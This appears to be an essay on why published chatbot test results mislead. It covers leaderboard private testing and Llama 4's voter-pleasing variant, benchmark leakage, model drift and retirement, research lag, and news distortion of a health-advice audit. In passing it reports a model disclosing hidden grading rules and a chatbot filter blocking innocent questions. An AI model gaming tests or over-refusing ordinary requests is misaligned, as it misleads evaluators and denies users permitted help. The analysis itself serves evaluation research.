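Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests, and these scored 1059 and 1097.

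LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test privately, capacity permitting. It also said that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error, which is true, though a company allowed to choose between them would still publish the higher one, 1069. LMArena further objected that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread, which is a fair criticism because the spread determines the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

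LMArena put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. New votes remove only the part of the gain that is due to luck. Any lasting difference between versions remains, and LMArena regards that as a real improvement that the leaderboard has helped the company find. Whether the product has improved depends on how well the voters represent its users and on whether the company releases the version they preferred.

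Access to the site's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

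This data is useful because some prompts recur. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They also trained three copies of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. On 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. On a general knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the one with none. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged the comparisons, so they don't show how much a company would gain with human voters. But the results do show that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving on a test of general knowledge.

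### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard. Meta said in its announcement that the score was for an "experimental chat version", but this was easy to miss. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, at first thought the ranked model was the one Meta had released (*Initial impressions of Llama 4*). The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters.

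The version that people could download ranked much lower on the leaderboard, behind several older rivals. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A developer who chose Maverick for its second place would have received a different and probably weaker model.

The leaderboard has since changed its rules. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required a company that wanted a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model was the same as the one it would release. Arena removes a model if the two turn out to differ. A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. The April rules also let a company choose the hidden instructions for its model, but the current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven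 AI Model Evaluation*, don't include that provision.

These changes address the substitution in the Llama 4 case and most of the effect of luck on scores. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a company can test, suggesting three at a time. Arena has done neither. Companies may still test several versions, see the results privately and receive conversation data to help improve their models.

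### When the test measures the wrong thing

An honest rise in score can also mean little to users if the test does not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Almost half of the definitions given for the qualities being tested were contested, and "harmlessness" is a typical example.

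A benchmark that scores harmlessness only by counting harmful answers rewards a filter like Meta AI's even when it blocks innocent questions. A test that also counted needless refusals would expose this. The review covers conference papers in general, few of which compare deployed chatbots, and its experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that had two reviewers. But a company whose chatbot has done badly can reasonably ask for the evidence that many of these papers lacked.

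### What the remedies cost

Researchers can keep their questions secret, which makes it harder for a company to train its chatbot on them or patch its answers to them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. Secrecy also prevents the company from checking whether the answer key is right or seeing what to fix. Researchers can reduce these problems by letting an independent expert inspect the questions. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance, to prove later that they didn't alter it.

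A benchmark also can't be kept fully secret, because the company's servers receive every prompt. Its scoring rules can leak too. One task in a coding benchmark asked for a four-part harmony without specifying how high or low each voice could go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four vocal ranges used by the grading software, though none of them appeared in the task. When solving 63 tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

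Rotating the questions, as the Stanford news test did every day, leaves companies little time to prepare. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three leading models were much worse at guessing the missing parts of newly generated questions than of questions from established benchmarks, which suggests they had memorized less of the new material. But somebody has to keep writing and checking new questions, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last, as the BBC's may have been.

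Testing without notice keeps a company from preparing a special version or adding temporary safeguards, though the company may still recognize testers who send hundreds of similar prompts from one account. It also means researchers cannot ask in advance which model and settings match the public product, so they are more likely to test the wrong version. They can still show the company the results before publication, as Gender Shades did.

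Releasing only a sample of the questions lets readers see what the test is like while protecting the rest. The sample should be random, because critics may otherwise suspect that the researchers picked the most embarrassing examples. Even then, a small sample is a weak check on quality. If 20 randomly chosen questions contain no mistakes, up to 14% of the full set could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. *M-GATE* releases illustrative examples that are not part of the live test, so readers can't use them to check the live questions.

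A public benchmark can still be useful if its maintainers report how far it has leaked. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants all leaderboard maintainers to publish their checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. Xiao and Cheng recommend publishing a ranking based on reworded questions alongside the usual one.

A study meant to change a product has to share some prompts and withhold others, because engineers need the failing prompts to fix the product and testers need unseen ones to check the fix. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions for later use. Researchers could split their prompts at random, use and publish one half, and save the other for the re-test. The halves would be about equally hard, and the company would not have received the second half before the re-test. However, using only half the prompts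 in each test makes the results less precise. With 100 prompts in each half, the margin of error on the change is about 13 points, so a real fall in failures from 40% to 30% could easily look like chance.

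## How long does a test result stay true?

A published score can be out of date because the company changed the chatbot after the test, or because the researchers took so long to publish that newer models had already arrived. Researchers can publish sooner, but they can't control when the company changes its product.

Even a fast study can be out of date by the time it appears. Nicholls and colleagues put their delusion study online about four months after running the test. By then, all four companies had released newer models, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, xAI released Grok 4.20 and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 the day after the paper appeared.

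### When the product changes

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, measured how quickly a result goes out of date by repeating a bias test over 13 months. Each time, a language model read a startup pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six ethnic or national groups. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). A model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch.

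The first round took place on September 14, 2025, the second exactly a year later, and the third five weeks after that. Altogether, Facchini made 248,400 API calls to models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Anthropic. By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and through the same route.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Minimum notice promised | Notice given |
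|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available a year later but behaved differently; shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from the service used in the test on May 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not documented |

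Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the company changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. Anthropic documented such a change on July 1, 2026, when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same underlying model and a new filter. In product drift, the company removes the model or puts a different one behind the name. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the change in a public changelog, but nothing in the model's responses revealed it.

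A model's test results can change even when its name includes a fixed date. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave graduates of elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later, with the same prompts, the gap was €12,966. Founders with French names had lost their advantage over those with White American names, and the penalties for having studied in China or Britain had shrunk by 60% and 79% respectively. There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, because changes this large across the nine effects Facchini measured would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any one bias is weaker, because no single change was statistically significant in the stricter of two analyses, which allows for the small number of founder names.

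The third round helps show how much of this was ordinary variation. GPT-4.1's preference for elite graduates changed about ten times as much over the year as over the following five weeks. But its preference for female founders changed as much in those five weeks as it had in the year, so the yearly change in that preference may be only ordinary variation.

The newer models also favored elite graduates. Facchini found this preference in all 16 runs on the main pitch, where each run tested one model on one date. Across six models and six pitches, it appeared clearly in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair, and chose it because it was large and common enough to track.

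The direction of the bias persisted, but its size varied widely. Because some models give larger sums than others, Facchini divided each gap by the standard deviation of the amounts, a measure known as Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Across the 16 runs, d ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

The bias could also change form. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite graduates €30,435 more than the others, and its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But elite graduates' lead in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, which a re-test of the amounts alone would have missed while showing a big improvement. For Mistral, whether the bias had grown depended on the measure. The gap in euros did not change significantly, but Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's investments varied much less.

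The study has several weaknesses. The software did not record which model produced each answer in 2025, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 was used in that round is the code that sent the requests. An outsider also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it without notice. The study tested old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI. For the other three companies, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a year's changes in how the company runs its models. Facchini also developed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data.

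Each model also had only one repeat test, five weeks later, which is not enough to measure normal variation. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates nearly doubled between September and October 2026, growing by about €34,000, and Facchini cannot say whether that was a lasting change or noise.

Researchers have known for years that test results can go out of date. Facchini cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June. They found large differences between the two months in how the models handled math, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated the models.

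Companies' promises offer little protection against a tested model being retired or changed. The minimum notice they state before retiring a model ranges from none to six months. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Anthropic promises 60 days in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and no contract Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool can serve as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any of these minimum notice periods.

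### Which version gave the answer?

To apply an old test result to a current product, a reader needs to know whether the product is still the version that was tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked how far public information lets readers tell. They scored nine companies that sell API access to their own models on up to 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a fixed version and whether a safety report names the exact version tested. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8.

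All nine companies include a version or date in their model names, and seven publish safety scores. But none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering an API request is the one that received those scores. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which test results apply to that snapshot. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had evaluated, though outsiders still had to trust Anthropic that the same version was answering them.

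Chatbots are even harder to trace. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none discloses which snapshot it runs on at a given time. Only Mistral lists chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Someone testing the ChatGPT or Gemini app can therefore record the date and the displayed name, but not the exact version.

One model name may cover many different systems. DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months, through ten documented releases. A paper that gives this name without a date could be describing any of them. A model can also remain in use after its maker has retired it. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. During those 143 days, an old result could still have described the model that some businesses' customers were using.

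Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary API access. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. A low score means outsiders cannot verify the link between a test and a product, not that the company secretly switched models. Companies often say they have fixed a flaw since a test, but without a verifiable link, readers cannot tell which version contains the fix. Nor can they tell whether the good safety scores that companies often cite apply to the chatbot they are using. Testing the product independently would help, although six of the nine companies have contract terms that might discourage it.

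### Variation from day to day

A chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow even if the company changes nothing. For the benchmark it launched in 2026, Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff examined the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on accuracy, use of sources, balance, whether the information was current, and whether the chatbot gave materially the same answer over time.

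Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But Full Fact found that models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Several models also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

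This variation can make a chatbot seem to have improved when it hasn't. If it answers a question correctly on a random 70% of days, a researcher who asks once in March and once in June has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a wrong answer followed by a right one. The chance of an apparent decline is also 21%. Asking many questions reduces the problem because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out.

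Daily questioning also shows that a test result can go out of date because the correct answer changes, even if the chatbot stays the same. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure. A chatbot that correctly described a benefit in March may mislead people in April if the government changes the rules. A re-test therefore needs an updated answer key as well as the original questions.

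### When the paper comes out late

Publication delay would do less damage if researchers started with the newest models, but many do not. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) analyzed 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Among the 12,668 papers whose models could be placed on the index, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test, or almost one generation of models. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

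The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text the researchers could analyze, only 18.4% gave a test date. For papers without a known date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median was 3.52. That figure doesn't rely on assumed dates, but researchers who report the date may also take more care to test a recent model.

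Vague product names add to the uncertainty. When a paper named only "ChatGPT", the main analysis treated it as GPT-3.5, even if a newer model was behind the name. An alternative analysis that accounted for the date reduced the median gap to 9.01 points, so vague naming explains only a small part of the gap. The papers also include every kind of practical test, not just comparisons of companies' chatbots. A model that trails the best available may still be what many people use, especially if they have free accounts.

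Readers may not notice that a result is about an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. This makes a paper less effective as a form of accountability, because no particular company has to answer for a general statement about AI.

The gaps above are measured at the time of the test, so any delay before publication adds to them. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If researchers test the best available model and publish fourteen months later, the expected gap on publication day is:

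14 points per year × 14/12 years ≈ 16 points

The actual scores fit this estimate well. In February 2025 the best model was OpenAI's o1, at 142.7. Fourteen months later, in early April 2026, it was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, which is 15.9 points higher. A tested model that started 3.5 points behind the best, like the one in the median paper that gives a date, would be about 20 points behind by publication, the same gap as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and GPT-5. By the same calculation, the delusion study's four-month delay added about 5 points to its gap.

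The index measures general ability, so these figures do not show how much safer or more honest the newer models are. Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that a result about an older model is not necessarily wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests on newer models to see whether the conclusions still hold.

The lag has grown especially long in medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest model a paper names to the paper's publication. This includes any time before testing began, so it is longer than the publication delay alone. The mean rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate the lag for only about half of the 11,628 papers they examined, mainly because they looked for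 model names only in titles and abstracts.

Some increase in the lag was inevitable, since the first widely used chatbots were only months old in early 2023. If medical researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families, the mean lag would have reached about 33 months. They switched to newer models, but not fast enough to keep the lag from growing.

Randomized trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tended to test particularly old models. The median trial appeared 21 months after its model's release, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the time it takes to run a trial. Among the papers with a measurable lag, 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among families still in development, trials lagged no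 further behind than other studies.

That comparison included 22 trials, too few to rule out a modest effect of slow research. The analysis also counted trials that named only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5, though some may have used a newer model. But if the explanation is right, researchers could make trials much more current without making them less rigorous.

### Which findings last?

A properly dated finding stays true, but after a while it can't be assumed to describe the current product. In the test of September 14, 2025, GPT-4.1 favored elite graduates by €16,950, and that will remain true of that test. GPT-4o's poor score in the delusion study is still relevant to people who used that model, although OpenAI has retired it.

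How long a test result stays true depends on the finding. Facchini argues that a bias found across a whole class of models is likely to persist, perhaps because companies train on similar data, while a measurement of one model stops being valid when the company changes or replaces that model. By this reasoning, the weak results in Hindi for all six models in the Stanford news test should outlast Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4, though only a re-test could confirm that.

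Test results may go out of date sooner for failures caused by limited ability than for failures of behavior, because general progress can fix limited ability even if nobody works on the particular problem. The BBC's two rounds of tests are consistent with this, since Gemini's accuracy improved after a model upgrade but its sourcing did not.

A company can also fix bad behavior quickly when it tries, as OpenAI's mental health update of October 2025 suggests. A paper that tested GPT-5 in September and came out in November could have been badly out of date on mental health, even though the product's name hadn't changed.

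Because results expire, a company can answer almost any criticism by pointing out that the test used an older version, as Google did after the CCDH and CNN test on violence. Facchini places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an old result is still valid. That makes sense when a business relies on last year's certificate that its hiring software is fair. But if critics had to meet the same burden, a company would benefit from replacing its model without fixing the flaw.

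A company whose chatbot gets a bad result should at least have to provide newer evidence. The company knows what it has changed and can run the published test on the new version immediately, while outside researchers may need months. Facchini found that the bias persisted in every successor model, which is another reason not to assume that a new version has fixed an old problem.

### Keeping results up to date

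The easiest remedy is for researchers to report exactly what they tested and when. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the level of AI capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting the core items would take about two sentences. Medical guidelines already require researchers to identify the model, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomized trials that named a model gave enough detail about it in their titles and abstracts. Journals could enforce the existing rules when researchers submit their papers.

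Researchers can also design a study so that they or others can repeat it. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the software had saved them all in 2025. It had not saved the label identifying the model that answered, and nobody can recover it now. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing medical trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model without starting over. When a company announces that it will retire a model, researchers could test the old and new versions on the same day, so that other changes over time would not affect the comparison. Even three months' notice would be enough if the test was ready to run.

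Re-testing on a fixed schedule can waste effort when nothing has changed and can miss an update between rounds. Facchini therefore recommends re-testing whenever a company announces that it is retiring or redirecting a model, or when the technical label on its responses changes. This works only if the company gives some sign of the change.

Abraham and Bucknall would put more of the responsibility on companies. Their proposal would require a full re-evaluation after a large change in a model's abilities, a significant shift in what it refuses to do, or a new dangerous capability. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a set threshold, the company would have to update its documentation. Companies would also have to disclose changes to hidden instructions, filters, search tools and similar components within a fixed period. The proposal's thresholds are only illustrations,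 and regulators would have to choose real ones. To keep companies from tuning their products to the fixed prompts, Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones.

University researchers could do something similar on a small scale without waiting for a law. They could ask a chatbot a short set of questions every day and run the full test only when its answers changed more than they usually do from day to day. The full test would need different questions from the daily check.

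A version label on every answer would make all of this easier, and some hosting companies already provide some of the information it would need. Replicate identifies each deployed model by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check whether the model has changed. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs a model, which can affect the answers. None of the other six hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined does this.

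Readers can't match a published score to the chatbot they are using if its label identifies only the underlying model. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same label in September and October 2026, even though its measured preference for elite graduates nearly doubled. The label would also need to change whenever the company altered the hidden instructions, filters, tools or settings.

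## What does press coverage add and distort?

Few people will check a chatbot's version or read a paper's methods section. Those who hear about a chatbot study usually do so through the news. A university cannot fine a company, so any pressure depends on customers, officials and investors learning of the result. But news coverage often omits details they would need to judge it, such as the model version and the test date.

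### How one study became news

A medical journal usually sends reporters a press release a few days before a paper comes out, under an embargo that lets them read the paper early if they agree not to publish until a set time. They can use those days to interview the researchers and ask companies for comment. When the embargo ends, many outlets run the story at once, and those short of time may just print the release.

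An audit of chatbots' medical answers, published in BMJ Open, spread widely. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller, a research associate at the Lundquist Institute in California, and six colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek 50 questions each. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per topic rated the answers, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional advice to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic. The paper appeared on April 14, 2026, fourteen months after the test.

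The figure of 49.6% depends heavily on the mix of questions. Half were closed, often with one correct answer, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" The rest were open-ended, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, gives enough of the counts to work out the others:

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic | Total problematic (%) |
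|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 | 40.0 |
| Open-ended | 51 | 34 | 40 | 59.2 |
| All | 126 | 75 | 49 | 49.6 |

The topic mattered even more. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at the University of Tübingen, wrote in an article for The Conversation, republished by ScienceAlert, that roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. The other three topics must therefore have averaged about two-thirds. Testing the same chatbots on different topics could have produced a headline figure of 25% or 66%.

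The researchers also worded questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. One asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, which assumes some are. Tiller defended this approach to NBC News, in *AI chatbots are giving people alternatives to chemotherapy, study finds*, saying that "a lot of people are asking exactly those questions" because they already have an answer in mind. Eickhoff thought the wording probably raised the error rates, but agreed that most people don't word health questions carefully. Leading questions are a good way to test whether a chatbot will correct a false belief. But the 49.6% failure rate applies only to these 50 questions, and estimating how often ordinary users get bad advice would require a sample of questions they had actually asked.

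### What the press release and the headlines left out

BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, gave the month of the test and explained the leading questions. It included the researchers' warning that this design may have overstated the problem, but only near the end, and its opening sentence described the questions as "clear evidence based questions". The Malaysian newspaper The Star printed that opening almost word for word in *Don't believe everything chatbots tell you* (2026).

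The release did not name the model versions. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The last is puzzling because OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with a newer model in July 2024. The researchers may have recorded the wrong version, but a reader who saw only "ChatGPT" would have no reason to suspect an error.

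Many headlines presented old test results as current. The Morning in Sri Lanka ran a Bloomberg story as *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* (2026). A Scottish politics magazine published Paterson (2026), *Chatbots give dodgy health advice half of the time, study finds*. Even a careful article from CIDRAP, a research center at the University of Minnesota, had a present-tense headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. A Washington Post story, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), was unusual in reporting that companies had since updated many of the models.

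| Report of the audit | Tense of headline | Test date? | Model versions? | Leading questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group, press release | No verb | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Morning | Present | No | No | No |
| Paterson | Present | No | No | Yes |
| Ticong | Past | No | No | In passing |
| CIDRAP | Present | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hedrih | Present | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Present | Yes | No | Yes |

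These six news reports are not a representative sample, but their reporters all had access to the same paper, and only one report named the versions. Such details would have taken little space, since Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* fitted the date and the leading questions into one short sentence near the top.

The Conversation also changed "problematic" to "wrong" when it ran Eickhoff's article as *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. According to HealthDay (2026), a "somewhat problematic" answer was one that lacked full context. Such answers made up 30% of the total, more than half of the problematic ones, and many may have contained no false statement.

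The Argentine outlet iProfesional told readers in *Alarmante informe* (2026) that half of AI's medical answers were incorrect. The article appeared in June, sixteen months after the test.

### Errors in both directions

Some reports got the findings wrong. In *AI chatbots are offering cancer patients alternatives to chemo and sparking concern* (2026), The Independent applied the "almost half" figure to answers about cancer treatment. Cancer was one of the two topics on which the chatbots did best, so this roughly doubled the true rate of problematic answers. Madhyamam's *Nearly half of AI chatbot responses on cancer treatment ‘problematic’* made the same mistake. The most alarming headline was probably Landymore's, *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. No cancer patients took part in the study, and the researchers had asked for alternatives to chemotherapy,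 a question Meta AI declined to answer.

The press release introduced an error by giving Grok's number of highly problematic answers as 29 out of 50, and Paterson repeated it. All five chatbots together gave only 49 such answers, or about ten each. The paper's abstract puts Grok 2.07 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which works out to about 15 highly problematic answers for Grok. The 29 is almost certainly Grok's total for both kinds of problematic answer, since Eickhoff puts that total at 58% of Grok's answers, or 29 out of 50.

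In any case, there was little statistical reason to single out Grok in a headline. The overall difference in quality among the five chatbots was not statistically significant (p = 0.566). If all five were equally good, there would still be roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one would look as unusual as Grok did. With 50 answers each, the margin of error on a chatbot's score is about 14 points, so Grok's 58% is hard to distinguish from ChatGPT's 52% or Meta AI's 50%.

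The Philadelphia Inquirer made the chatbots look better by reporting that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, when the correct figure is one in five of all answers, or two in five of the problematic ones. The release made the chatbots look worse by saying that the answers came with "few caveats or disclaimers". According to Ticong, the study found that 179 of the 250 answers advised seeing a medical professional, ranging from 44 of 50 for Gemini to 28 of 50 for ChatGPT.

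### Do press releases cause the exaggeration?

Research on health news suggests that much exaggeration is already there in the press release. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

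| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it (%) | News stories that contained it, if the release did (%) | News stories that contained it, if the release did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Animal results applied to people | 36 | 86 | 10 |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases misled reporters. Press officers and reporters may have exaggerated some of the same findings independently. But there was little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which weakens the main excuse for exaggerating.

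Adams and colleagues (2019) tested a remedy in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomized trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested headlines that matched the strength of the evidence, explicit caveats about cause and effect, or both. When a release carried a caveat, about 20% of the news stories did too, compared with none when it did not. But press offices could reject the suggestions, and when the groups were compared as randomized, 15% of stories carried a caveat where one had been suggested, against 10% where it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. More cautious headlines did not reduce coverage.

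Neither study covered chatbots, where the typical exaggeration is to turn a result about one version into a claim about AI in general. More than half of the paper abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor examined also generalized in this way. The BMJ Open case also shows the limits of a better release, since several reporters left out the test date and the use of leading questions even though they had this information. Reporters may be more likely to keep caveats that are in the same sentence as the main number. For example, the release could have opened with "In February 2025, experts judged half of five chatbots' answers to deliberately leading health questions to be problematic." The *CHART Checklist*, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, already asks researchers to state each model's name and version, which press officers could copy into the release.

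### What the companies replied

Press coverage can prompt a company to respond when a researcher might not be able to. In a 2024 study of health disinformation, Bacchi, Modi and colleagues reported weaknesses in chatbots to the developers, who did not respond. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI did respond when NPR covered two critical studies of ChatGPT's medical advice in March 2026. A spokesperson said that one study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, and that the other had tested an older version with some problems that OpenAI had since corrected. Because OpenAI made the claim about corrections publicly, researchers can test it.

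The BMJ Open audit got much less response from companies. The Washington Post asked for comment on it and on a second study, in JAMA Network Open, which had tested 21 models on medical cases. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. Only Anthropic gave a statement, saying that its policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions, but its model Claude was tested only in the second study. The article reported no reply from Meta, though it mentioned that Meta had announced a health-focused AI update on April 8. The audit appeared six days later, so the news coverage cannot have prompted the update.

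The audit also gave companies little reason to respond. It found no clear winner or loser, so no company had to explain why a competitor did better, and the products had changed since the test. NPR's reporters had more success with their propaganda test, which covered current products, and they shared the failed questions with Microsoft. A reporter covering an academic study could likewise try a few of the failed questions on the current chatbot before calling the company.

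### Does coverage reward alarming studies?

Researchers, journals and universities all benefit from attention, so they have some reason to prefer designs that produce frightening numbers. A leading question is more likely to get a bad answer, and coverage often repeats the resulting percentage without the question. Some designs also suggest an obvious headline. The BMJ's Christmas issue, known for light-hearted research, included a study that gave chatbots a screening test for cognitive decline. The press release, Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia*, reported that "older" versions did worse, like older patients, though a simpler explanation is that earlier models were less capable.

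Reporters can also lead with the worse half of a mixed result. In the JAMA Network Open study, models failed more than 80% of the time when suggesting possible diagnoses from basic details such as age and symptoms. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%. The Washington Post reported both results but led with the "failing grades". That emphasis is reasonable, because someone typing symptoms at home seldom has laboratory results. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot would care at least as much about its accuracy with those results.

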